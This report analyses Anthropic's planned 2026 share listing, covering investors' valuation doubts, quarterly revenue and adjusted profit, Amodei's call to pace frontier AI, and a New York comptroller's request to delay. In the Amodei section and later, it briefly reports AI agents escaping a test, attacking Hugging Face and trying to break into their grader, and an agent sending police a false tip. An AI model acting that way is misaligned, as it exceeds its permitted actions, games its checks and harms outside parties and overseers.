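# Anthropic's IPO plans in October 2026: investors' doubts about the price and officials' calls for delay

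## Anthropic and its planned share sale before mid-October 2026

Anthropic, a San Francisco company, builds and sells access to the Claude family of artificial intelligence models. In the autumn of 2026 it was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public, and investors were discussing a valuation of around $2 trillion. In mid-October some investors objected that this was too high. At the same time, Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller (its elected chief financial officer), asked Anthropic to delay the sale until it had dealt with risks in its safety practices and governance.

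Former leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Ortutay and Condon (2026) in *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, and his sister Daniela is a co-founder. Most of the public knows Claude as a chatbot, but Anthropic focused early on selling to businesses. These customers pay largely by the amount of text Claude reads and writes, and they often build it into their own products. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, mainly attributed Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI, to this early focus. Axios also saw a risk in relying on businesses, because some were already reconsidering their AI bills and looking at cheaper models.

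A few of those customers account for much of the revenue. The top 1% of customers generate 80% of enterprise revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Said to Postpone IPO to Just Before Midterms*. When Anthropic's revenue reached the $5 billion mark in 2025, about $1.2 billion of it came from Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools that run partly on Claude.

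Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Its purpose, as Axios quotes it, is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ..." Axios thought this might lead some investors to value the shares lower. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees hold no financial stake in the company.

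### How a US listing works

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The registration document, Form S-1, contains the prospectus, which sets out the company's financial statements, the risks it faces, and the rights attached to each kind of share. Companies usually send the SEC a confidential draft first and revise it, often several times, in response to questions from the agency's staff. The staff check whether the company has disclosed what investors need to know. They do not judge whether the shares are worth the price or whether the business is good for the world, so a company can describe a grave danger in its own products and still get through the review.

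The company publishes the draft once it is reasonably complete, and outsiders can then read the full accounts for the first time. A company that first filed confidentially must publish at least 15 days before it starts its roadshow, the formal sales tour.

US rules let a company sound out large institutions, such as pension and mutual funds, before its prospectus is public, and the banks handling the sale bring in their own analysts as well. Investors can't place binding orders at these meetings, but the banks get a first idea of what price the market might bear. The press also hears talk about valuation, usually from unnamed people who attended.

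On the roadshow, which typically lasts a week or two, executives present the company to fund managers, now with a published price range, while the banks collect orders. The evening before trading begins, the company and the banks agree on a single price, and the banks sell the shares at that price to the investors they choose. Until that evening, the company can still postpone or cancel the sale.

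When the shares start trading on an exchange, their price may jump or fall immediately. The company gets none of a first-day rise because it has already sold its shares at the price set the night before. A reported valuation around the time of a listing can therefore refer to several quite different numbers: the early talk, the published range, the offer price, or the first day's closing price.

Each of those numbers is a valuation, meaning the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. A fully diluted valuation counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive as well as those the company has already issued, so it is always the larger figure. The public normally buys only a small part of the company. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to PYMNTS, and raised a record $86 billion, according to Ortutay and Condon. New shareholders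 therefore bought roughly a twentieth of the company, and the price they paid per share was used to value all of it.

Investors often compare valuations using the revenue multiple, which is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue. A $2 trillion valuation is 20 times yearly revenue of $100 billion and 40 times yearly revenue of $50 billion. Fast-growing companies tend to quote annualised revenue, which is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. This gives a lower multiple than last year's revenue would, and it is a fair measure only if the recent pace holds.

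### From the May funding round to the September postponement

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. A listing at $2 trillion would slightly more than double that valuation in about half a year.

The formal process began on 1 June, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement. The notice was only two short paragraphs because securities law tightly limits what a company may announce at this stage. Anthropic said the step gave it "the option to go public" after the SEC's review, depending on market conditions and other factors. It had not yet set the number of shares or the price. Axios calculated the next day that Anthropic could list by mid-August if it kept to SpaceX's timetable. August is a poor month for share sales because many bankers and investors are away, but Axios counted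 Anthropic among the few companies that could sell shares in any market.

Anthropic did not list its shares in August. On 4 September Reuters, in a report relayed by PYMNTS, cited unnamed sources who had expected Anthropic to publish its prospectus as early as that week. They now expected it in late September, with marketing to investors from mid-October at the earliest and a listing a few days before the US midterm elections of 3 November. Anthropic first wanted to settle a $15 billion revolving credit facility, a loan that a borrower can draw on, repay and draw on again. Meetings with analysts would follow. Companies usually leave a few weeks between those meetings and the public prospectus, but one source expected a shorter gap because the analysts already knew Anthropic well.

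Reuters treated the delay as ordinary, and there is no strong reason to think it meant more. Companies often move their dates while they deal with markets and regulators. The same report included the figure of $2 trillion, which came from investors. Anthropic declined to comment and had still not published a price. People were therefore arguing in October about an expectation, which a seller has little reason to discourage.

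### Amodei's case for a slower pace

While the sale moved forward, the company's leaders were arguing in public that AI was moving too fast. On 4 June, three days after the confidential draft, Anthropic published a blog post in favour of having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" worldwide. ("Frontier" means the most advanced models.) Tech Brew called the post a call for a global slowdown and found the timing ironic. But the sentence it quotes supports only having the option to pause, which means building the agreements and checks that would make a pause possible. A company can want those without wanting to use them yet.

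In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay posted on his personal website on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee had resigned days earlier with a statement accusing the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives."

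One of Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind was the speed of AI progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Left unchecked, this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

His other reason was an incident in July, in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a controlled test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and they also tried to break into the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers,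 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presented this as a worry rather than a calculated forecast. He also did not treat the incident as OpenAI's problem alone, since milder ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

He had not always thought a slowdown would be useful. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he wrote, models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show such behaviour, and researchers can study it. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

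The plan itself has three parts, and they ask very different things of different people:

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside staff with ongoing, employee-like access check safety practices, report incidents and examine how a company trains its models | Each company; Anthropic committed itself at once and asked governments to require the same of others |
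| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards, and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | AI companies in democratic countries, with government help where the law stands in the way |
| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them | The US and other democratic governments |

Anthropic's only unilateral promise was to let evaluators in. The limits on speed belong to the middle step, which needs the other companies' cooperation. Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and he argued that developers would lose no commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown. By that reasoning, Anthropic can slow down and sell shares around the same time without contradiction, because the leader keeps its lead if every leading company slows together. But this depends on the others agreeing, and a company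 that has just raised a great deal of money from the public has more to lose if they do not.

### The replies from Altman and Musk

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered within hours. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces his post on X. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea", and added "we will do the same." He promised details soon. Musk's full reply was "Dario is right", according to Brewster's (2026) article of that title. He endorsed the general case but did not promise to let outside evaluators into xAI. Neither rival committed to a particular limit on speed.

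Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators' access was permanent, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that it would do much to restrain anybody. Amodei had pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the state requires it and can impose heavy fines, while evaluators invited in by a company have no such backing. He quoted the writer SE Gyges, who said that METR, the non-profit evaluator Amodei had named as an example, has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke.

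Karpf also argued that if the evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic, and if they earn a fraction of that, they will eventually apply for jobs there. This is the weaker half of his case. Bank supervisors also earn less than bankers, and Karpf accepts that they do some good, so the legal force behind them must be what matters. Amodei partly agreed with him about legal force, since he asked governments to make the arrangement compulsory for other companies, but in September 2026 it depended on Anthropic keeping its word.

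On 17 September, four weeks before the comptroller's letter, Karpf said he believed that Amodei's concern was sincere but came second to the business. He cited the share sale as evidence, saying that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public."

### The target moves to mid-November

Ingham (2026), in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*, reported on 13 September that OpenAI had put off its own listing until 2027. In June, Axios had expected investors to have both companies' prospectuses by the time Anthropic set its price, but they would now have to value Anthropic without its closest rival's accounts for comparison.

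Late September passed without a public prospectus, and by October Anthropic was aiming to list in mid-November, after the elections instead of just before them. To allow for the 15-day wait and a roadshow of about a week, it had to publish the prospectus before the end of October. On 13 October the prospectus was still confidential, so investors had to judge a price of $2 trillion from press reports and whatever Anthropic chose to tell them privately.

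## Investors who thought $2 trillion was too much

On Wednesday 14 October, Dario Amodei and Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, met investors at the company's headquarters in San Francisco. Most of the guests were among its most prominent investors, according to Vinn and Sen's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say* (2026). Anthropic wanted likely buyers to get to know the company before the IPO, and it presented its results for the third quarter, which had ended two weeks earlier. The Information wrote in November, in *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*, that the executives had also set out to "assuage concerns" because revenue growth had fallen.

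### The figures from the meeting

Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than the second quarter's $11.6 billion. Growth had been much faster in the second quarter, when revenue was about two and a half times the first quarter's $4.7 billion. Vinn (2026), in *Anthropic's Q3 revenue surges 45% to nearly $17 billion*, got all three figures from one investor who attended. Dina (2026) noted in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* that the Financial Times and Bloomberg had reported the same third-quarter figure.

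Wheatley (2026) pointed out in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* that the Financial Times' source had not said whether the figure was gross or net revenue. When a partner such as Amazon sells Claude, gross revenue is everything the customer pays, and net revenue excludes the partner's share. Investors had a fresh reason to care about such details. A week earlier, the Financial Times had cut its figure for OpenAI's annualised revenue from about $68 billion to $50 billion because of a miscalculation, and the Nasdaq index fell 1.25%.

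Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its prospectus on 2 November. Revenue was $16,956 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), so growth was nearer 47% than the 45% investors had heard.

### What the adjusted profit left out

Anthropic also told the meeting that it had made an adjusted profit, which leaves out costs the company chooses to exclude. *Anthropic says revenue jumped to nearly $17 billion last quarter* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% and positive adjusted free cash flow (roughly, the cash left over after running costs and investment). This was Anthropic's second adjusted profit, although Wheatley called it the first. Fortune (2026) had already reported positive adjusted operating income for the second quarter.

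The measure excluded pay in shares and charitable contributions, according to the amended prospectus. None of the reports that Dina read on 15 October explained this. By this measure, Anthropic earned $2.5 billion in the quarter, $300 million more than in the previous one, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. But under standard accounting rules, it made an operating loss of $567 million.

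The two exclusions therefore add up to about $3.1 billion. A programme that matches employees' donations accounts for $2.0 billion, none of it paid in cash. Share-based pay presumably accounts for most of the other $1.1 billion. Investors who expect the donations to shrink might overlook them, but share-based pay is harder to overlook because each new share an employee receives slightly reduces every other shareholder's stake in the company.

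Anthropic mainly blamed its operating loss on the donations and the $5.0 billion it spent on computing capacity at short notice, but it did not exclude the computing spending. *Investors Disturbed by Anthropic's Financial Data* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the company as profitable only under a method that stripped out most of its expenses. If Wilkins meant this measure, he was wrong, because the exclusions came to less than a fifth of the $17.5 billion in operating expenses. He may have meant the gross margin of more than 80% reported in The Irish Times' *Anthropic tells investors it will be profitable for second straight quarter* (2026), which leaves out the cost of training models and the revenue Anthropic shares with partners.

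The margin in the prospectus was 15%, higher than the 11% investors had heard in October. The 11% figure may have been an early estimate, or Anthropic may have defined it differently. Either way, the margin had shrunk from 19% in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic did make a profit on the adjusted measure, but that measure doesn't reflect the much larger net losses and compute commitments in the prospectus.

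### Who said $1.5 trillion

Early accounts of the meeting were favourable. Dina's summary, published on the morning of 15 October, cites Reuters as reporting that attendees left upbeat about growth and the path to profit. Bloomberg had found prospective investors who thought a fair valuation was between $1.8 trillion and $2 trillion.

Later that day, however, Vinn and Sen reported that some current and prospective investors were weighing a lower valuation, citing four people familiar with the matter. Three of the four said investors who had been at the meeting discussed a figure of around $1.5 trillion. The four declined to be named because they were not authorized to speak publicly. They said the results had eased some worries about the cost of developing AI, but the slower growth had disappointed some investors.

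The Information reported the story first, according to Colliander's (2026) article *Investerare prutar på Anthropic* in the Swedish business paper Realtid. In The Information's *Anthropic's Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation*, some attendees expected that the company would have to keep its valuation target "in check". Its follow-up, *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?*, suggested that Anthropic had waited too long to go public.

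Wilkins also relayed The Wall Street Journal's report of the 45% rise to nearly $17 billion and Business Insider's judgment that the quarter fell far short of the growth needed to justify $2 trillion. He added a social media post from the market research blog Geiger Capital that amounted to "Not good enough" and included no calculation. In another post, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic, shared a headline that put the revenue needed to support the valuation at about $190–200 billion by 2028. Marcus did not think Anthropic would come close to that figure.

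Later accounts conflated these reports, describing the doubters as wanting both "about" and "below" $1.5 trillion. The October figure, "around $1.5 trillion", came from three of Reuters' sources. Wilkins, who wrote "about", and Colliander, who used the Swedish equivalent of "around", were both repeating Reuters. *Anthropic's $2tn IPO bet divides analysts* (Mawson, 2026) reports that by 27 October Reuters was giving a range of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, which put the doubters' figure at the bottom of the range. The lower figures appeared in November. *Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion* (2026) cites Bloomberg for a range of $1.4–1.5 trillion after the briefing, and The Wall Street Journal for three large prospective investors who wanted a lower price, one of them close to $1 trillion.

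A conversation among "some" investors, described by three unnamed people, is thin evidence for a specific price. "Some" could mean a few small funds or half the investors present, and the account doesn't show how much money they planned to spend.

These investors would benefit from a lower price. A fund that puts $1 billion into the IPO gets 0.05% of the company at a $2 trillion valuation and about 0.067%, a third more, at $1.5 trillion. Prospective buyers therefore gain from press reports that enthusiasm is cooling, whether or not they would pay more in the end. This is a good reason to treat $1.5 trillion as an opening bid.

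Current holders have the opposite interest, because a lower price reduces the value of their shares. But few of them were about to sell. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists about 801 million shares offered by the company and only about 24 million offered by existing holders. A lower price would mostly hurt Anthropic, which would raise less cash or have to issue more shares. To raise $100 billion, it would have to sell 5% of the company at a $2 trillion valuation and 6.7% at $1.5 trillion, and the larger sale would dilute existing holders more.

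Vinn and Sen wrote that current investors were among those considering the lower valuation. A current investor's view counts for a little more than the same view from an outsider, but one who plans to buy more shares in the IPO might prefer a lower price.

The $2 trillion figure deserves the same suspicion. It came from six of Anthropic's backers, who told the Financial Times in August that they expected an IPO at that price, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). They presumably owned shares. Neither number came from a disinterested party, and Anthropic had confirmed neither.

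### The case for a lower price

The doubters' case rests mostly on revenue figures that Anthropic later filed with the SEC, so it doesn't depend on who they were. Quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion is $67.2 billion a year if the pace holds. At $2 trillion, a buyer would pay about 30 times that, at $1.5 trillion about 22 times, and at $1 trillion about 15 times. Paying 30 times revenue makes sense only if revenue grows a great deal, so the growth rate matters to a buyer at least as much as current revenue.

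In August, Dina calculated that $2 trillion was 43 times the revenue Anthropic had last disclosed, and argued that this was still cheaper than some AI stocks. By October, revenue had grown enough that the same hoped-for price was 30 times revenue. That was not necessarily a bargain, because investors had accepted the higher multiple when revenue was more than doubling in a quarter, and growth had since slowed.

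The May funding round is a better guide because investors actually paid the price. They valued Anthropic at $965 billion, between 20 and 21 times its annualised revenue, which Fortune reported was passing $47 billion. The same multiple applied to $67.2 billion gives about $1.4 trillion. Someone who thought $1.5 trillion was fair in October was therefore offering slightly more per dollar of revenue than the May investors had paid, for a company that was growing more slowly. The May investors did accept shares they could not easily sell, a drawback that a public listing would remove, but being able to sell easily would have to be worth a lot to justify paying 30 times revenue instead of 21.

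Anthropic's growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. The slowdown in dollars matters because a company's percentage growth falls even when it adds the same amount every quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue told to investors | Revenue in the filings | Increase in dollars | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $4,731 million | | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $11,555 million | $6,824 million | 144% |
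| Third | $16.8 billion | $16,956 million | $5,401 million | 47% |

The increase fell by about a fifth, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. The drop is slightly larger in the rounded figures that investors heard in October, from $6.9 billion to $5.2 billion. This compares only two quarters, and the second quarter may have been exceptional, but a change like this would worry a buyer who was paying for acceleration.

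An older figure supports the same conclusion and is more worrying. Annualised revenue had reached $65 billion by the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Third-quarter revenue, annualised, was only slightly higher. If July brought in a twelfth of $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion, then August and September averaged about $5.7 billion each, 5% above July. On that assumption, most of the quarter's growth had happened by the end of July.

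This comparison depends on how Anthropic calculated the $65 billion. If it scaled up only the last few days of July, revenue for the whole month was lower, and the later months were better than the comparison suggests. Still, the measure seems to track reported revenue fairly well. It passed $47 billion in May, the middle of the second quarter, and revenue for that quarter works out at $46 billion a year. The comparison with July is probably the best argument the doubters had, but none of the October reports of investors' doubts includes it, although all the numbers were public by then.

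Falling technology shares in mid-October also strengthened these investors' case. On the day after the meeting, the shares and bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, dropped sharply. Vinn and Sen noted that the data centre operator SB Energy had delayed its listing in September and that Holtec Nuclear had withdrawn its own. Investors who could buy shares in other AI companies at lower prices than a week before had less reason to pay full price for a new one. It is hard to know how much of the drop to $1.5 trillion came from the falling market and how much from Anthropic's results, since both happened within two days.

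### The reply: 45% a quarter is a lot

Growth of 45% a quarter would be extraordinary if it lasted a whole year. Revenue would multiply by about 4.4, taking Anthropic from $67 billion a year to almost $300 billion, and a $2 trillion valuation would then be less than seven times revenue. To investors who expected that growth, the difference between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion would matter little.

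The company also had not clearly missed the revenue target behind the $2 trillion price. In August investors expected annualised revenue of $100–120 billion by the end of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is heading toward the largest IPO ever*. The third-quarter average approximates the pace in mid-August, a quarter and a half before the end of December. Growth of 45% a quarter from then would bring annualised revenue to $117 billion by the end of the year. If quarterly revenue instead rose by a constant $5.2 billion every three months, the figure would be $98 billion, just below the range. Only the slower pace implied by the July figure would leave Anthropic well short.

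Marcus's benchmark is easier to meet than he suggests. To take in $190–200 billion during 2028, Anthropic would need to grow by about 15% a quarter from its third-quarter level, a third of the rate that disappointed investors. If its quarterly revenue instead rose by $5.2 billion each quarter, it would take in about $223 billion that year. Marcus could still be right if the increases keep shrinking, but the October results alone do not show that revenue will fall far short.

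The compounding argument assumes that the growth rate will hold, but that rate had just fallen from 144%. To grow by 45% in each of the next four quarters, Anthropic would have to add about $23 billion of revenue in the last of them alone, more than four times what it added in the third quarter of 2026. The table compares that path with two slower ones. All three start from the figures given to investors in October and are illustrations, not forecasts.

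| Path over the next four quarters | Annualised revenue, third quarter of 2027 | $2 trillion as a multiple | $1.5 trillion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows 45% every quarter | $297 billion | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Revenue grows by $5.2 billion every quarter | $150 billion | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| The increase shrinks by a fifth every quarter | $116 billion | 17.2 | 12.9 |

Suppose a buyer is willing to pay ten times the revenue he expects the company to have a year later. The multiple of ten is arbitrary, but every offer relies on some such multiple. If revenue keeps growing at 45%, he could pay almost $3 trillion in October 2026. If it rises by a constant dollar amount, he should pay $1.5 trillion, and if the increases shrink, less than $1.2 trillion. Two sensible investors who have both read the accounts correctly could therefore disagree by $500 billion on price because of a small difference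 in their growth forecasts.

The slowdown also does not necessarily mean that customers were losing interest. Deutscher reported that Anthropic paid a premium for computing capacity in the third quarter because demand for it was higher than expected. A company with too few customers would probably not have needed to do that, although some of the capacity may have gone to training new models instead of serving customers.

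One investor, Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides Management, defended the company. He pointed to its positive free cash flow and said that growth had accelerated in October, according to a Stocktwits article that Colliander cites. If he was right, the doubters were extrapolating from a temporary lull in the third quarter. A figure for annualised revenue at the end of October would have largely settled the question, but Anthropic left that figure blank when it amended its prospectus on 2 November.

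## Mark Levine's letter asking Anthropic to pause the IPO

On 14 October, the day investors met Dario Amodei in San Francisco, New York City comptroller Mark Levine wrote to Amodei asking Anthropic to pause the IPO until it had dealt with the dangers of its technology. Levine objected to the timing rather than the price, so a lower valuation of $1.5 trillion, at which the doubting investors would presumably have bought, would not have satisfied him.

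### What Levine asked for

News of the letter broke on 15 October. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (Eastmoney) published one of the more detailed accounts, *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026). Levine mentioned the growing concern about AI safety and reminded Amodei that he himself had called on the industry to slow down. Levine argued that caution should govern when a company goes public as well as how fast it innovates. He urged Anthropic to pause the IPO so that it could fully address these problems, which investors would also have to assess.

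Press accounts mostly paraphrase the letter rather than quote it, but they largely agree that Levine was worried about governance, safety and the pace of development, as Law360 reported in *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. He called the risks unprecedented and cited warnings in Anthropic's own reports that AI models acting on their own might sabotage code, help with fraud or manipulate information, according to the Taiwanese article *Anthropic 拚 2 兆美元 IPO 紐約審計長警告 AI 風險* (方, 2026). He also raised the broader dangers of people misusing AI tools or losing control of AI systems, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). On loss of control, he again relied on Amodei, citing the gravity of the chief executive's own concerns, as the French site Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA* (2026) reported.

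Levine also discussed the letter in an interview with CNBC. He wanted Anthropic to pause the IPO until it had fully and transparently answered the concerns it had itself raised, and to focus on those risks in the meantime.

It is much less clear what would have counted as a full answer, because the accounts mention no deadline, no list of reforms and nobody to judge whether Anthropic had done enough. On safety, Levine presumably used "fully" to mean something like a credible plan with outside checks, since nobody knows how to guarantee that no danger remains. On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR, the non-profit evaluator, would get employee-level access to assess the risks of its models. This was at least a step towards transparency, but it evidently did not satisfy Levine, who was still calling for action in November.

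The pace of development is harder still, because Amodei wanted the leading developers to slow down together, and Anthropic could not bring that about alone. If Levine meant that the whole industry had to slow down first, Anthropic's competitors could have blocked its listing by not slowing down. If he meant that Anthropic should slow down by itself, he was asking for more than Amodei had proposed.

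Governance would have been the easiest part of the letter to make specific. In June, Kyle Seeley, the head of stewardship at New York State's pension fund, had suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI not follow SpaceX in moving their legal home to Texas. Anyone can check whether a company has met that request. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026), some investors preferred Delaware because its laws protect shareholders' access to the courts.

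A pause would not have been unusual. The smart ring maker Oura and Bamboo Insurance had both put their listings on hold that autumn as interest rates rose, 方 reported. But those companies were waiting for the market to improve, which they could see for themselves, while Anthropic would have been waiting for Levine's approval, or perhaps for its own judgment that it had done enough. Waiting could also have been expensive. Only five larger companies had listed in the United States in September, raising a total of $1.9 billion in the slowest month since March, and a company that gave up a November date could not count on a better market in the new year.

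### How much the city had at stake

Levine's office put the city pension funds' stake in Anthropic at about $7 million, and CNBC reported that it was less than $10 million, all of it through private markets. At $7 million, the stake was about 0.002% of the $330 billion in assets the funds had at the end of August.

The funds provide retirement benefits for more than 750,000 people. If Anthropic had become worthless in October, the funds would have lost about $9 per person, out of roughly $440,000 in assets per person. Ordinary changes in the portfolio are far larger. The portfolio was worth $308.83 billion in early January, according to the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Mark Levine Announces the Appointment of Monte Tarbox* (2026), and by the end of August it had grown by about 3,000 times the value of the Anthropic stake.

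A listing would increase the stake because the city invests partly through index funds. An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, generally in proportion to each company's size. One of the lists the city follows is the Russell 3000, which covers most of the US stock market. A spokesperson for Levine said that once index funds included Anthropic, the city's pension funds would automatically become long-term investors in it.

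This could happen quickly. The New York Times' *Anthropic’s Call for A.I. Nonproliferation* reported that FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell 3000, and Nasdaq had both agreed to let very large companies into their indexes within days of listing, while the S&P 500 still required them to wait at least 12 months. Major pension funds had opposed faster entry. Democracy Now!'s *Anthropic Confidentially Files for IPO as Sen. Sanders Calls for 50% Tax* pointed out in June that several index providers had also changed rules that kept out unprofitable companies, so people saving for retirement could end up owning SpaceX whether they chose to or not. The same concern applied to Anthropic because it had an operating loss.

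The size of the new stake is hard to predict because index providers normally count only the shares that the public can trade, which at first would be a small part of the company. As a hypothetical example, if the funds had $100 billion invested in the Russell 3000 and Anthropic made up 0.1% of the index, they would own $100 million of Anthropic. If its share of the index rose to 1% as early investors became free to sell, the funds would own $1 billion, which is more than 140 times their October stake but 0.3% of their assets.

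### The argument and its weak points

Levine's case for a pause, as the press reported it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Amodei, who knows the technology well, believes that advanced AI carries grave risks and that its developers should slow down.
2. Risks that call for caution about the pace of development also call for caution about the timing of an IPO.
3. A catastrophic safety incident after the listing could badly damage the share price.
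4. The city's pension funds would by then be shareholders, without having chosen to be.
5. Anthropic should therefore pause the IPO until it has fully and openly dealt with the risks.

Levine started from a strong position because Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already said in public that AI is dangerous. A city finance official would struggle to prove that, and Levine did not need to. An investor who dismissed the danger would have had to explain why Amodei was wrong about his own products.

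Postponing a sale of shares could slow the development of AI only indirectly, however, possibly by delaying funding. The proceeds would go almost entirely to Anthropic, which could spend them on computing power and train stronger models sooner. But a short pause would have done little to slow this work. With the money from the May funding round and positive adjusted free cash flow, Anthropic could probably have kept training new models through several months of delay.

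Pressure from shareholders is a better connection. Shareholders who had paid 30 times revenue would want fast growth and would be unhappy if Anthropic held back a profitable model for safety reasons. It makes sense to decide how the company will resist that pressure before it has millions of new owners. Anthropic was already working on one answer, supervoting shares for its seven founders, which The Information reported could protect them from outside shareholders. Those shares would also give a pension fund less say, which is a good reason for its representative to speak up before the listing.

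A catastrophe would probably hurt the share price. If Claude played a part in a disaster, Anthropic could face lawsuits, lose customers and have to withdraw its best models. The effect of smaller incidents on the price is less clear. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in September an AI agent built by Anthropic got out of control and sent US police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to 东方财富网. Yet Anthropic's backers were expecting a $2 trillion valuation in August, and the investors who wanted a lower price in October complained about growth.

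Those investors may have considered the danger of a catastrophe and thought it small, or they may not have tried to put a price on it, in which case Levine was right that they needed to look harder. Without a public prospectus, most of them couldn't yet read what Anthropic had to disclose about its risks. But if investors did take the danger into account, the shares would be cheaper to compensate buyers for the risk, so the danger is a reason to lower the price rather than delay the IPO. Index funds pay the market price, so they depend on other investors to get it right.

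The argument's main weakness is that a delay would not have made a disaster less likely or less severe. Anthropic would have gone on building and selling its models as a private company. If one of them had then caused a disaster, the losses would have fallen on the existing owners, including the founders, the employees and the investors who bought in May. The city would have lost its $7 million but avoided the larger loss on its index funds.

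Levine could accept this and still want a pause, since his duty is to the members of the city's pension funds, not to Anthropic's earlier investors. But those members would benefit little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the index funds would own $100 million of Anthropic and that there is a 5% chance each year of a catastrophe that makes the shares worthless. Listing a year later would then save the pension funds $5 million on average, or about $7 per member.

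If the same catastrophe also took 1% off the value of everything else the funds own, they would lose $3.3 billion whether or not Anthropic had listed. A 5% yearly chance of losing that much is an average loss of $165 million a year. The botnet attack that Amodei feared would cause this wider kind of loss, because most of the damage would fall on other companies, many of which the city's funds own. On these assumptions, reducing the yearly chance of such a catastrophe from 5% to 4.8% would save the funds an average of about $6.6 million a year, which is more than they would gain by staying out of the shares for the whole year.

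A pause would therefore be worth having mainly if Anthropic used it to do something about safety that it would not otherwise have done. Levine's request is suited to this because he attached a condition to the pause, and a company eager to list has a strong reason to meet such a condition. But Anthropic could respond to that incentive only if it knew what would end the pause, so the lack of a clear test weakens the best reason for making the request.

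New York's constitution protects the pensions that public employees have earned, so the city must pay more into the funds if their investments do badly. If Anthropic's shares collapsed, city taxpayers would bear most of the funds' loss, and a retired teacher's monthly payment would normally stay the same.

### What the comptroller could and could not do

Levine had no power to stop the IPO. A city comptroller has no role in the SEC's review or in the company's choice of date.

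Levine's power comes from his role as investment adviser and custodian to the city's five public pension systems, but he shares investment decisions with their trustees. The largest system, the Teachers' Retirement System, has about $120 billion, according to *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry* (2026). Digital Journal's headline, *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026), slightly overstates his authority, because the request came from Levine and the accounts of the letter do not mention a vote by any of the systems' boards.

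The trustees do not always follow the comptroller. Shortly before Levine took office, one board postponed a decision on the money BlackRock and Fidelity managed for it, although his predecessor, Brad Lander, had wanted it to act. In the New York City Comptroller's *Statement from Comptroller Lander on Decision by Pension Board to Table Action*, Lander responded that much more remained to be done about climate risk, and he left that work to Levine.

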